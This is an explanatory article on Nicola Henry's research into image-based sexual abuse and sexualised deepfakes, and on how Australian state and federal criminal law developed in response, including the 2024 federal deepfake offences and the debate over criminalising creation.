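# Nicola Henry's proposals for Australian law on image-based abuse and deepfakes

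## Henry's research and the legal gap it described

Image-based abuse means creating, taking or sharing intimate images of someone without their consent, or threatening to do so. An intimate image is, broadly, a nude or sexual photo or video of someone, though the exact definition varies by statute and some statutes include altered or synthetic images. Much of this abuse requires only a camera and a phone. A newer form is the sexualised deepfake, a realistic but fake nude or sexual image of a real person, made with AI. Some people make them with "nudify" tools, which are apps, websites or chatbots that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Over roughly the past decade, Australian parliaments have created criminal offences and civil penalties for this conduct, and Nicola Henry's research has informed many of them.

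Henry is a socio-legal scholar at RMIT University in Melbourne and deputy director of its Social Equity Research Centre. According to her RMIT staff profile, *Nicola Henry*, she has worked on gender-based violence for more than 25 years and sits on an expert advisory group for the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator. She wrote most of her early work on intimate images with Anastasia Powell, also of RMIT, and Asher Flynn of Monash University.

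### The case against "revenge porn"

In the mid-2010s journalists and politicians mostly called the problem "revenge porn". Henry, Powell and Flynn (2017), in *Not Just ‘Revenge Pornography’*, rejected the phrase, partly because it implies a single motive. Their earlier research had found that people also used images to control or intimidate someone, to make money, for sexual gratification or to gain status, and that the perpetrators included friends, relatives and strangers as well as former partners. One of their examples involved no relationship to avenge and a picture that few people would call pornography. A nurse in New South Wales photographed the genitals of an anaesthetised patient, who suspected that the nurse wanted to ridicule her body size.

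The second half of the phrase, "porn", also troubled them because it likens the images to a legal, commercial product and so implies that the person depicted helped to make it. The phrase also directs attention to sharing, although much of the harm comes from secret filming or threats. Such threats are often called "sextortion". The perpetrator threatens to release an intimate image unless the victim pays, sends more images, agrees to sex or, in some domestic violence cases, drops a complaint to police.

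A Senate inquiry that reported in 2016 examined the sharing of private sexual images "with the intention to cause that person harm". A criminal offence with that wording would miss anyone who shares images for money or for a laugh. A consent-based offence depends instead on the depicted person's lack of consent, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the sharer intended or caused harm.

Accounts differ slightly on who introduced the replacement terms. RMIT University's *Research tackles image-based abuse and instigates legislative reform* credits Henry and her team with introducing "image-based abuse". Other scholars credit two British law professors, Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, with "image-based sexual abuse". The claims are compatible because they concern different phrases. Henry and colleagues also placed McGlynn and Rackley "at the forefront" of changing the language. For their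 own usage, they cited remarks by Powell in the *Sydney Morning Herald* in October 2015, a month before the McGlynn and Rackley submission, which they also cited. Many academics, now including Henry, prefer "image-based sexual abuse".

### Three sources of law

Australia is a federation in which the states and territories make the general criminal law, including offences such as stalking, blackmail and voyeurism. The Commonwealth has no general power over crime, but the constitution gives it power over postal, telephone and similar services. It uses that power to criminalise what people do through a "carriage service", the statutory term for phone and internet services. State law therefore covers someone who hides a camera in a bathroom. If he posts the video online, federal law can also apply. If he only holds up his phone to show the video to friends, he has not used a carriage service,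 so only state law applies.

A regulator can also act under civil law, without police or prosecutors. It can order a website to take an image down, or ask a court to impose a civil penalty, a sum the wrongdoer pays to the state without a criminal conviction. When Henry, Powell and Flynn published their report in May 2017, the federal government had promised such a scheme but not yet legislated for it.

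At that point only Victoria and South Australia had specific offences of distributing an intimate or "invasive" image without consent, or threatening to. Elsewhere, victims had to rely on older laws. The nearest federal offence was using a carriage service to menace, harass or cause offence. It was broad enough to apply, but many of the legal and law enforcement experts Henry and colleagues interviewed said it was not well known and police seldom enforced it in image cases. State prosecutors could bring charges of blackmail, voyeurism, indecency or stalking if the conduct fit one of those offences.

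Civil law offered breach of confidence, copyright and anti-discrimination claims, but each had limits. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photo, so it could help a victim who took a selfie but not one photographed by a hidden camera. A paper attached to *Question taken on notice*, Henry and Powell's written answers to a New South Wales parliamentary committee, showed that sexual harassment law in many jurisdictions covered only settings such as workplaces and schools. The larger obstacle was that victims had to fund their own cases. Henry and her co-authors called the whole arrangement "piecemeal". They asked for a specific federal telecommunications offence and for state, territory and federal laws giving people a right to sue over invasions of privacy.

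Henry and Powell wanted the right to sue individuals limited to intentional or reckless invasions of privacy. Suppose a woman sends a man an intimate photo, he leaves his phone lying around, and a third person finds the photo and posts it. Henry and Powell would have let the woman sue the person who posted it, but they thought it unfair to hold the phone's owner liable for carelessness. They supported liability for negligence for corporations, including news media, and for law enforcement bodies.

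### What the surveys measured

The argument for new law rested partly on numbers, which barely existed for Australian adults before Henry and Powell began collecting them. In January 2015 Henry and Powell surveyed about 3,000 Australians aged 18 to 54, matching the sample to census estimates for age and gender. The questions on images formed one part of a wider survey on digital harassment. Of those who answered, 10.7% said that someone had taken a nude or semi-nude image of them without permission, 10% that someone had distributed one, and 9.6% that someone had threatened to. (The 2017 report gives the survey's date as 2014.)

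The 2017 report drew on a second survey, from 2016, of 4,274 Australians aged 16 to 49. The survey covered photos and videos in which the person was nude, had breasts or genitals visible, was engaged in a sex act, or was showering or bathing, as well as images taken up skirts or down blouses. Henry and colleagues found that 23% had experienced at least one form of abuse, which they publicised as "1 in 5". The most common form was taking images without consent (20%), followed by distribution (11%) and threats (9%). Victims of threats were the worst affected, with 80% reporting distress consistent with moderate to severe depression or anxiety, compared with 67% of people whose images were taken without consent. This is the main evidence behind Henry and colleagues' insistence that the law should cover threats as well as sharing.

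Most respondents (80%) agreed that sharing a nude or sexual image without permission should be a crime. Many of them also blamed victims, with 62% of all respondents agreeing that a person who sends such an image is at least partly responsible if it ends up online.

In 2019 Henry's team ran a larger survey of people aged 16 to 64 in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The "one in three" figure that RMIT University quotes comes from this survey. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, give the exact rates as 35.2% in Australia and 39.0% in the other two countries. For their own study, they surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023 and found a rate of 24.5% in Australia.

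The most recent study covers only AI-generated image-based abuse. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), Henry and her co-authors surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States and published the results in November 2026 in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*. They counted people who, since turning 18, had found that someone had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them, or had shared or threatened to release such an image. The rate was 7% overall and 7.7% in Australia. Almost 87% of victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances.

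| Survey | Respondents | Acts counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | About 3,000 Australians, 18–54 | Taking, distributing and threats, each reported separately | 10.7%, 10% and 9.6% |
| 2016 | 4,274 Australians, 16–49 | Taking, distributing or threats | 23% |
| 2019 | Australia, New Zealand and UK, 16–64 | Taking, sharing or threats | Australia 35.2% |
| Mid-2023 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Taking, altering, stealing, sharing or threats, since age 18 | Australia 24.5% |
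| Published November 2026 | Over 7,200 adults in Australia, UK and US | AI-generated images only: creating, sharing or threats, since age 18 | 7%; Australia 7.7% |

The figures in the last column cannot be read as a trend, because the surveys covered different ages and behaviours. The 2016 and 2019 samples included 16- and 17-year-olds, while the 2023 questions left out anything that happened before a respondent turned 18. Younger people report more abuse in every survey that breaks the results down by age. The 2023 study also counted two acts, altering and stealing images, that are not among the three behaviours in the 2019 total. The Australian total fell by almost a third in four years, but the reported rate of non-consensual sharing rose from 11.0% in an earlier eSafety survey to 15.9% in the study by Umbach and colleagues. They suggest that part of this increase may be real, perhaps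 because people spent more time online during the pandemic, but they advise caution about all such comparisons.

The AI figure has a similar problem. In the ten-country survey, 8.0% of respondents said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way, a description that covers ordinary photo editing. An earlier study led by Umbach, which asked about deepfakes, found 1.2%. Because the results are this sensitive to wording, the 2026 figure of 7% is best treated as a first measurement.

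All of these surveys also miss abuse that victims don't know about. "The true scale may be even greater", Henry said of the AI study in The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026). Google helped to pay for the research, according to the same article, and Umbach, the lead author of the ten-country study, works for Google. These ties matter when the subject is the regulation of technology companies, although Henry used the 2026 results to argue for heavier duties on them.

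### Is the abuse gendered?

In Henry's surveys, men report being victims of image-based abuse at least as often as women do. This complicates the way campaigners and scholars often describe such abuse, as a form of violence against women. In 2016 the rates were 22% for women and 23% for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 2023 survey they were 22.5% and 26.6% among Australians, with overlapping margins of error. The Australian gap was wider for sextortion, at 13.1% of women and 18.8% of men, and Henry told The New Daily (2024) that this surprises many people. The gap was wider still in the 2026 AI study, at 3.8% for women and 10.2% for men, according to Xinhua.

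By contrast, *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), by Flynn, Powell and others but not Henry, describes technology-facilitated sexual violence as gendered in both nature and impact, and cites research in which women experience it at disproportionately higher rates. That category is much broader and includes online sexual harassment, so the two sets of findings do not directly conflict.

Henry has responded by separating how often the abuse happens from who commits it and how it affects people. The surveys are fairly consistent on perpetrators. Victims in 2016 said the perpetrator was male in 54% of cases and female in 33%, and the ten-country figures were similar. Women were more likely than men to name a partner or ex-partner (39% against 30%). They were also more likely to fear for their safety. Among people who had received threats, half of the women had this fear, compared with 42% of the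 men. In the ten-country study, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health, and twice as likely to say the perpetrator had abused them in other ways. Women in the 2026 study also reported worse effects than men.

Even the equal rates of victimisation in 2016 may hide a difference between men and women. Women were victims as often as men, although far fewer of them had taken the risk of sending a sexual image of themselves to someone they knew only online (21%, against 37% of men).

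Umbach and colleagues add that women may be less likely to find out, because men sometimes pass images of women around privately to bond with one another or to show off. This is plausible, but a survey of victims cannot test it, and some male victims must be unaware too. The gap in reported harm also calls for caution. One Mexican man in the study said he had kept quiet "so as not to be seen as weak", and men who think that way may also play down their distress in a questionnaire. Henry and Powell had similarly argued years earlier that expectations about masculinity can shape the experience of male victims and make it gendered in its own way.

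The claim that the abuse is gendered holds up reasonably well for perpetrators, abuse by partners and reported harm, but Henry's Australian data do not support the claim that most victims are women. In 2017, Henry and colleagues similarly called image-based abuse "gendered in some ways" and urged policymakers to look beyond gender. The widest gaps in their survey were by disability, Indigenous status and sexuality. Victims made up 56% of respondents who needed assistance because of a disability, 50% of Indigenous respondents and 36% of lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents. A consent-based offence applies to all of these people on the same terms. The differences matter more for decisions about support services, where counting victims alone would ignore the greater fear and harm that women report.

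## Criminal offences in the states and territories

In 2013, South Australia created the first Australian offence specific to image-based abuse, and Victoria followed in 2014. Henry, Powell and Flynn wanted other parliaments to build on these laws, but they found faults in both, some of which involved only one word.

### The first two laws

The South Australian law made it a crime to distribute an "invasive image" of someone without their consent, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. Prosecutors had to show that the distributor knew, or should have known, that the person depicted did not consent. An image was invasive if it showed someone engaged in a private act, or undressed with their bare genital or anal region visible. Images of people in public places did not count.

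Henry, Powell and Flynn (2015), in *Submission to the NSW Standing Committee on Law and Justice Inquiry*, objected to the word "invasive" because it implies that someone did wrong in making the image, when the victim may have taken it herself or a couple may have taken it together. They preferred Victoria's term, "intimate image", which covered sexual activity, people shown in a sexual manner or context, the genital or anal region and, for women, the breasts. In Victoria, distributing such an image was a crime with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, and threatening to distribute one carried a maximum of one year.

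Victoria's offence depended partly on community standards of acceptable conduct. A court had to consider what the image showed, how it was taken and shared, and how far the sharing affected the victim's privacy. Henry and her co-authors did not object to this test, but could not tell how courts would interpret "malicious distribution" or whether third parties who passed an image on would be liable.

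In a submission to a Senate inquiry in early 2016, they also wrote that it was unclear whether "communicate", part of Victoria's definition of "distribute", covered showing someone a printed photo or a phone screen. The definition also included "exhibit", so the gap may have been smaller than they feared. Any gap would matter, though, because federal law does not cover showing an image in person.

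Henry still treated both states' laws as models, and in SBS's *Federal government must consider 'revenge porn' laws, criminologist says*, she urged the Commonwealth to follow them.

### The 2016 Senate inquiry

The Senate's Legal and Constitutional Affairs References Committee received 32 public submissions, heard witnesses in Sydney on 18 February 2016 and reported the same month. Henry, one of the witnesses, described her survey with Powell but acknowledged how little anyone knew about the effects on victims. She said researchers were relying on anecdotal evidence from the media and on academic articles by people who had spoken to victims.

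The committee's first recommendation was that governments stop using the phrase "revenge porn" in legislation and formal documents. Its second was that the Commonwealth create offences of knowingly or recklessly recording or sharing an intimate image without consent, and of threatening to take or share one, whether or not the image exists. Its third was that the states and territories enact the same or substantially similar offences.

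Henry, Flynn and Powell had argued for much of this, but so had many others. The committee chose the term "non-consensual sharing of intimate images", which the Australian Women Against Violence Alliance had used throughout its submission, rather than Henry, Flynn and Powell's term at the time, "image-based sexual exploitation". The Sexual Assault Support Service had endorsed the latter at the hearing.

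Henry and her co-authors wanted to limit the offence so that it would not catch people who pass on an image without knowing its history. According to Parliament of Australia's *Legislative responses*, the committee report's chapter on criminal law, they wanted it to apply only if the accused "knows, or has reason to know" that the person depicted did not consent. The committee wrote that other submitters did not support this, and cited Victorian Women Lawyers and the Sexual Assault Support Service. But those groups mainly opposed any requirement to prove harm or an intent to cause it, and Henry and her co-authors' test contained neither requirement.

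A consent test had broad support. The New South Wales prosecution office argued that there could be "no innocent intent" in sharing such an image. Women's Legal Services NSW was open to including harm in the offence in its submission, but by the hearing it had decided that lack of consent should be enough. Other witnesses wanted intent or harm included to make clear when the offence applied. In *Committee views and recommendations*, the final chapter of the Parliament of Australia report, the committee agreed that consent should be central and rejected requiring either intent or harm.

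The inclusion of recklessness owed more to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, which pointed out that it will sometimes be uncertain whether, or when, a person stopped consenting. Recklessness normally means going ahead despite a known risk, so it covers someone who ignores that uncertainty and shares the image anyway. It is also easier to prove than knowledge. The phrase "reason to know" could also cover a person who never thought about consent but should have.

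Henry, Flynn and Powell argued that a separate offence for threats would show how serious the harm is, for example when someone uses an image to coerce a victim into sex. Lawyers gave the committee similar evidence from their own cases. The Queensland Law Society had heard of people in family court disputes threatening to put images on Facebook unless the other side settled. Alexis Davis, a lawyer who made her own submission, described clients who were so afraid of a partner releasing recordings that they would not talk to police, and who ended up as defendants in domestic violence proceedings. Women's Legal Services NSW told the hearing that prosecutors should not have to prove the image exists, because its clients often did not know whether it did and were frightened by the threat anyway.

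Henry and her co-authors wanted the offences to cover altered images, such as a victim's face pasted onto a pornographic photo, and warned that leaving them out would create a "loophole". They also wanted the law to make clear that distribution includes showing an image to one person. Goldsworthy and Raj (2016), in *Submission to the Senate Inquiry*, asked whether showing a colleague a picture on a phone would count, and wanted the law to cover printed copies. The committee did not go as far on altered images, and it declined to recommend definitions of "sharing" or "intimate". It only urged governments to consider the issues, so each parliament had to decide whether to cover fake images.

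### New South Wales

Before 2017, New South Wales prosecutors had to rely on general offences, such as publishing an "indecent article". They used that offence to convict a Sydney man who had posted six nude photos of his former girlfriend on Facebook. Henry and colleagues thought it a poor fit because the statute defined "indecent" by the standards of "respectable people", which implied that the problem was the woman's photos rather than the man's decision to post them.

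A state parliamentary committee was then examining remedies for serious invasions of privacy. Henry, Powell and Flynn supported a right to sue, but told the committee in September 2015 that specific criminal offences should come "first and foremost". The committee had no remit to propose new offences, but in its March 2016 report it expressed concern about the gap in criminal law. The government replied that changing the criminal law would be the most effective response. According to the law firm TurksLegal (2020), the government also noted the Senate committee's support for offences in every jurisdiction.

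In September 2016 the government published a discussion paper on how to frame the offences. The 30 submissions it received overwhelmingly supported making the conduct a crime. The notable exceptions were from the Law Society of New South Wales and two criminal law academics, Tyrone Kirchengast and Thomas Crofts, who argued largely that civil law was more appropriate. In a civil case in 2015, the Western Australian Supreme Court awarded a woman almost $50,000 for the embarrassment and distress she suffered after her ex-partner posted explicit photos and videos of her on Facebook.

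Henry, Powell and Flynn had called that case ground-breaking, but warned that other courts might not follow it. They also objected that suing is expensive, that existing laws fit the abuse poorly, and that civil cases treat it as a private dispute and do little to deter it. The objection about cost is strong. The one about deterrence is harder to assess, because in 2015 they offered no evidence that the risk of a criminal conviction would deter people more than the risk of having to pay $50,000.

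The Crimes Amendment (Intimate Images) Act 2017 added three offences to the New South Wales Crimes Act: recording an intimate image without consent (section 91P), distributing one without consent (section 91Q) and threatening to do either (section 91R). The maximum penalty for distribution is three years in prison, a fine or both, according to the law firm AC Law Group's guide, *Distribute intimate image without consent (revenge porn) laws NSW*. The table compares the Act with the main proposals in Henry, Powell and Flynn's submissions and with the Senate committee's position.

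| Henry, Powell and Flynn's proposal | Senate committee, 2016 | New South Wales Act, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The sharer must know, or have reason to know, that the person did not consent | Knowledge or recklessness | Knowledge or recklessness |
| No need to prove intent to harm | Agreed | No such requirement |
| Make threats a crime | Agreed, even if no image exists | Threats to record or distribute |
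| Cover altered images | Left to each government | Covered |
| Count showing an image as distribution | Left to each government | Covered, including in person |
| Judge what is "intimate" by the standards of the victim's own community | Left to each government | Not part of the definition |

The New South Wales definition includes an image "altered to appear" to show a person's private parts or a private act. A man who pastes his former partner's face onto a photo of a pornographic actor and emails it to her employer therefore commits an offence by sending it. A law limited to images of a person's own body might not apply, because the body in the photo is not hers. Section 91Q applies only to distribution, and whether making a fake image should itself be a crime became a separate debate.

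The last row of the table is the clearest case in which the Act did not follow the joint submission. The Senate inquiry had heard that a photo of a Muslim woman without her hijab can be as damaging as a sexual image. A definition based on private parts and private acts would not normally cover such a photo.

Legal scholars who later examined the reform judged that the joint submission and one from Clare McGlynn were instrumental in shaping the substance and form of the Act. The state's Attorney-General, Mark Speakman, used Henry's support to promote the bill. His media release reported that she had given it "a tick of approval" and quoted her calling it "an excellent model". Bronnie Taylor repeated the praise in parliament and cited the team's survey.

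The Act closely resembles the submission, but that alone does not show that the submission influenced it. By the time the government consulted, the Senate committee had endorsed a consent test and Victoria had been using the term "intimate image" for two years. Henry's praise shows only that she approved of the bill. The same scholars identified other reasons why it passed with cross-party support, including media coverage of hacked celebrity photos and politicians' worries about teenagers. The best evidence of influence is on two points that the Senate committee had left open, altered images and showing an image in person, but other people were also asking for change on these points.

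Much of the parliamentary debate was about teenagers. The shadow attorney-general noted that the new law would apply to anyone who received a sexual image and showed it to someone else without consent. He also pointed out that laws on child abuse material still applied to teenagers who willingly sent each other images. Under the Act, the Director of Public Prosecutions must approve any prosecution of a person under 16 before it begins.

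### The other states and territories

The Australian Capital Territory also legislated in 2017, and the Northern Territory, Queensland and Western Australia had followed by 2019. Tasmania did not join this round of reform.

The Senate committee's work had some direct influence on these later laws. The Northern Territory Law Reform Committee attached the Senate recommendations to its *Report on the Non Consensual Sharing of Intimate Images*. It recommended an offence of publishing an intimate image by any means without consent, even if the person shown had agreed to its creation, with exceptions for the news media, the administration of justice and approved research. In Queensland, prosecutors must prove lack of consent, among other elements, beyond reasonable doubt, according to Queensland Courts' *Distributing intimate images*, a set of suggested jury directions last reviewed in January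 2025.

The state and territory laws share a basic idea but differ in their details, although the Senate committee had wanted them to be uniform. The Australian Federal Police had told the committee that uniform legislation would be "most helpful" to investigators, who often deal with offenders and victims in different states.

### Policing and the limits of criminal law

An offence does little for victims if police do not investigate it. Henry and Powell interviewed 30 people in three states between September 2013 and February 2015, in a study led by Powell. Twelve were police from specialist sexual offences and computer crime units, eight worked in legal services and ten worked in domestic violence and sexual assault services. The interviews covered abuse through technology in general, including online harassment and cyberstalking as well as intimate images.

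The researchers set out to ask about adults, but police kept raising the exploitation of children first. They described offenders who posed as teenagers online, obtained a sexual image and then used it to demand more. Police and support workers also reported cases involving adults, but Powell and Henry concluded that people often played down this abuse as less than "real" harm. They supported their interviewees' calls for clearer criminal laws and more police training and support.

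The study is a limited guide to policing today because most of the interviews predate the specific offences. The researchers also found participants partly through their own contacts and police agencies' recommendations, and officers in specialist units probably know more about online abuse than the officer at a local station who takes a victim's first report. The study is better evidence of the obstacles police faced than of how often victims got a poor response.

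Police evidence to the Senate inquiry suggests that some of those obstacles would remain under any offence. The Northern Territory's police commissioner said officers had received six reports in the second half of 2015, none of which had led to a prosecution. The territory had no specific offence then, but the commissioner also blamed the difficulty of identifying people who posted through overseas platforms. The Australian Federal Police said images sent from phone to phone can be very hard to recover, and that offences involving physical contact would always take priority because resources are limited. The Senate committee recommended basic training on image-based abuse for all police. Training could improve how officers treat victims, but deleted images would still be hard to recover and investigators would still have limited time.

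Although Henry and her co-authors emphasised new offences, they had never presented criminal law as a complete answer. In their 2015 submission they wrote that neither civil nor criminal law can stop an image from spreading once it is online. They thought criminal law could still mark the conduct as serious and spare victims from having to pay for their own cases. They also wanted websites to adopt clear rules and ways to report images, hotline staff to learn about victims' legal and non-legal options, and schools and public campaigns to challenge victim-blaming.

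More recent research at RMIT by Gemma Stevens, a criminologist who completed her PhD there, indicates that the criminal process can add to the harm. She described her conclusions in RMIT University's *Without centring victim-survivors, image-based abuse laws fall short* (2026). Victims often said they met the same shame and disbelief in the legal process that had led them to seek help. They wanted people to believe them and act, for example by removing images quickly, and they wanted perpetrators to apologise or face meaningful consequences. Stevens called for specialist police training and more ways to seek redress outside the criminal courts.

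## The 2024 federal deepfake offences and the question of creation

New South Wales law had covered altered images since 2017, but the federal offence often did not. It applied to people who used a carriage service to menace, harass or cause offence and, in doing so, transmitted "private sexual material". Material was private only if a reasonable person would expect privacy in the circumstances. That test suits a real recording, such as a couple's bedroom video, but is hard to apply to a deepfake because the person depicted was never in the circumstances shown.

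Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues*, the main chapter of a Senate inquiry's report, includes an example that the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions gave the inquiry in 2024 to explain the limits of the existing law. If someone placed a victim's face onto a publicly available pornographic video, the result would generally not be private sexual material, because the victim could not expect privacy for an ordinary picture of her face. If the offender had instead altered a sexual photo that she had shared privately, the offence for private sexual material would probably have applied. Nudify tools work from ordinary clothed photos, so the law was weakest against the fakes that are easiest to make. Prosecutors could still charge the basic offence of menacing, harassing or offensive use of a carriage service, but without the heavier penalty for private sexual material.

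### What parliament enacted

Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, introduced a bill targeting sexually explicit deepfakes on 5 June 2024, a month after federal, state and territory leaders met to discuss gender-based violence. Parliament passed it on 21 August, as Dreyfus (2024) announced in *New criminal laws to combat sexually explicit deepfakes*, and it took effect on 3 September.

The *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* dropped the privacy test. Prosecutors must now prove that the accused used a carriage service to transmit material of another person who is, or appears to be, at least 18. The material must show, or appear to show, the person in a sexual pose or activity, their sexual organs or anal region, or, if the person is female, her breasts. The accused must also have known that the person did not consent to the transmission, or have been reckless about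 whether they consented. The offence covers real, altered and wholly AI-generated material. Separate laws on child abuse material apply if the person is, or appears to be, under 18.

Recklessness is wider here than in ordinary criminal law because it includes giving no thought to consent. Someone who forwards a fake nude of a colleague to a group chat without wondering whether she agreed is reckless. Jonathan Clough, a law professor, pointed out to the inquiry that prosecutors would not have to prove the absence of consent as a separate fact, and he thought they should. Several witnesses also wanted the bill to define consent. The Attorney-General's Department preferred the ordinary meaning, free and voluntary agreement, partly because the Law Reform Commission was already examining how federal law deals with consent. Parliament did not adopt Clough's suggestion or add a definition.

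The Act has exceptions for transmission for law enforcement, for court or tribunal proceedings, for a genuine medical or scientific purpose, and in any other case that a reasonable person would consider acceptable. In deciding what a reasonable person would accept, a court considers matters such as the content, the circumstances, the effect on privacy and the relationship between the sender and the person depicted.

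The maximum penalty is six years in prison, or seven if the sender was also responsible for creating or altering the material. That wording is not limited to deepfakes, so it appears to cover a man who takes a real photo of his partner and later posts it. The maximum is also seven years if courts had already made three or more civil penalty orders against the sender for certain breaches of the Online Safety Act.

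Several submitters thought three orders was too many, and the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed one. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the committee that, to her knowledge, nobody had offended more than three times under her office's scheme. Queensland police said that civil orders do not show up in an interstate criminal history check. The department replied that three orders would show a continuing pattern of conduct, and that the earlier federal offence had used the same number. The committee recommended reviewing the threshold after two years, and the government accepted this in the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs*. The Act reached its second anniversary in September 2026, but the response set no deadline for finishing the review.

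### Henry and the bill

Henry made no submission to the inquiry under her own name. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and Additional Information* lists 35 submissions, including one that is confidential and one whose author's name the committee withheld. The report's main chapter quotes her colleague Asher Flynn at length and also quotes a submission by Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak, but does not cite Henry.

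A week after Dreyfus introduced the bill, Henry published *What to do if you or someone you know is targeted* (2024), prompted by fake sexual images of about 50 students at a Victorian school. She advised victims on reporting the abuse and finding help, and did not discuss the bill. She wrote that sharing a deepfake of an adult without consent was already a crime. This is compatible with the prosecutors' evidence, because state offences could apply where the federal one did not. In March 2024, Flynn, Anastasia Powell and two co-authors had written for 360info that Australia's image-based abuse laws covered sharing or threatening to share sexualised deepfakes of adults everywhere except Tasmania. The bill therefore added a second offence with a heavier penalty in most of the country, and did more to fill a gap in Tasmania.

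The Act is close to the consent-based federal offence that Henry, Flynn and Powell sought in 2016, and it covers altered images, as they asked. It is slightly stricter on sharers than their "reason to know" test, because someone who shares an image without considering consent is reckless even if nothing about the image gave reason to doubt it.

The main difference is that the Act lacks the offence of threatening to share an image that the three researchers had also wanted. Prosecutors can use the older offence of menacing or harassing someone if the threat comes by phone or online, but a threat made in person is left to state law. The eSafety Commissioner told the inquiry that sexual extortion was the form of image-based abuse people most often reported to her office.

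Henry's evidence on gender also differs from the figures the committee cited, including one study's estimate that 99% of victims of deepfake pornography were women. In the ten-country survey described in Henry's article, 3.7% of Australians said they had been victims of deepfake pornography as adults, and in the survey overall men were more likely than women to report it. The two kinds of figure are hard to compare. The company Sensity AI, for example, monitors videos posted online and has found that about 90% of non-consensual sexual deepfake videos feature women, but such counts give little indication of how many private individuals have been targeted.

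### Objections to the offence

Most submitters supported the bill's purpose. In its 2024 submission summary, *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024*, the Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, agreed that federal law should contain clear offences of this kind. But it thought the bill could catch a good deal of innocuous conduct and leave police and prosecutors to decide what was really criminal. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction*, the report's first chapter, records a similar concern from the Senate committee that checks bills for their effects on rights. The committee asked whether the offence would extend to real images of non-sexual nudity now that the privacy test was gone.

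A tourist might post a beach photo with a topless woman in the background, probably without thinking about her consent. The department relied on the exception for transmission that a reasonable person would find acceptable to deal with such cases. The Law Council and Clough wanted acceptability written into the offence itself, as in Victoria, so that prosecutors would have to address it in every case. Under the Act, the tourist must first point to some evidence that the exception applies. This burden is light, but until the tourist meets it, posting the photo satisfies every element of an offence with a maximum penalty of six years' imprisonment.

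Senator Paul Scarr suggested keeping the old offence and amending it to deal with deepfakes. The government replied that the new offence would treat real and fake material equally and would suit future technologies. That explains why a single offence covers both, but not why the privacy test had to be removed for real images as well.

In a joint submission, the New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and Scarlet Alliance, a sex workers' organisation, argued that the offence protected victims too little because it would not cover material that only alludes to sexual activity. They also called the focus on criminal penalties reactive and wanted more effort to prevent abuse and help victims. They noted that the states and territories already had laws against sharing intimate images. The department said the federal offence would complement those laws and give state police another charge to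 use.

Both submissions objected to the penalties. State and territory maximums were around three years, so the Law Council feared that two people who did the same thing could face very different sentences depending on which law the police chose. It also thought recklessness was too low a standard of fault for an offence with a maximum of six or seven years, but Flynn thought it useful that a person who gives no thought to consent still commits an offence. The civil liberties council and Scarlet Alliance warned that a seven-year maximum might expose some offenders to supervision or detention after their sentences end.

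The department pointed out that six years was also the maximum for the offence the bill replaced. This only partly answers the objection, because the old offence required the sender to have menaced, harassed or caused offence. The Human Rights Commission and the Senate committee considered the penalties proportionate to the harm.

Although the Act protects adults, children as young as ten can be charged under it, because ten is the age of criminal responsibility for federal offences. In June 2024 a Melbourne school expelled a boy who had used AI to make sexual images of a female teacher, according to Henry's article. The federal offence can apply to a student who shares such images. The Law Council wanted prosecutors to need the Director's consent before charging anyone under 16, as in Victoria and New South Wales, and police to be able to issue cautions. Flynn also supported a consent requirement.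 The Australian Federal Police replied that it had never charged anyone under 18 under the existing law and would decide each case on its facts. For children between 10 and 14, prosecutors must also prove that the child knew the conduct was seriously wrong. Parliament did not add the consent requirement, so older teenagers depend mainly on police and prosecutors deciding not to charge them.

### Making an image without sharing it

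Under the federal Act, making a deepfake matters only if the maker also transmits it. A man who makes fake nudes of an adult colleague and keeps them on his laptop commits no offence under the Act. If she were under 18, making or possessing them would be a crime.

Flynn told LSJ, in *Deepfake sexual material bill introduced*, that she found it "disappointing" that the bill did not make creation itself an offence. She, Powell and their co-authors had argued in 360info that outlawing creation would probably also make nudify apps harder to advertise. McGlynn and Toparlak based their case on harm, calling the making of sexual deepfakes "the new voyeurism". They pointed out that secretly watching or filming someone can be a crime even if the victim never finds out and the offender never means to share anything. They added that leaving creation out of the bill would signal that the conduct was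 acceptable.

The comparison with voyeurism answers the objection that an unseen image hurts nobody. It is weaker in another respect, because a voyeur sees the victim's actual body while the maker of a deepfake sees an invented one. Supporters of a creation offence would reply that the wrong is using someone's identity sexually without their consent. The Human Rights Commission took much the same view, and wanted the law to recognise the violation even when the maker keeps the image for "solely personal purposes".

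The obstacle to a federal offence of creating these images was constitutional, and the Parliament of Australia chapter records nobody arguing that people should be free to make them in private. The Attorney-General's Department said that the Commonwealth has limited power to create criminal offences and that the states usually deal with images that are made but not shared. Two lawyers who gave evidence disagreed, reasoning that making AI images necessarily involves a carriage service. A website or an app that sends photos to a server does involve one, but some AI models run entirely on a person's own computer. Clough suggested relying on the power to carry out Australia's international obligations, or creating an offence of accessing the material instead.

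A creation offence would also be hard to enforce, because police will rarely learn of an image that its maker never shares unless they search the device for another reason. It would cover people with very different motives. Flynn's research found that some people make these images to humiliate or control a victim, while others make them as a joke, as when men make one of a friend who is about to marry. If the offence depends on consent, those men commit a crime unless the friend agreed. This may be the right result, but it makes decisions about whom to charge more important, especially when teenagers are involved.

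Henry describes the gap in her articles but does not ask parliaments to fill it. In September 2025, she wrote in *Australia set to ban ‘nudify’ apps. How will it work?* that creating digitally generated intimate images of adults was a crime only in Victoria and New South Wales. The New South Wales offence was not yet in force, and she omitted South Australia, whose parliament had passed an offence in May that took effect that November. The article was mainly about the federal government's plan to restrict nudify tools, and Henry argued for education and support services alongside duties on technology companies.

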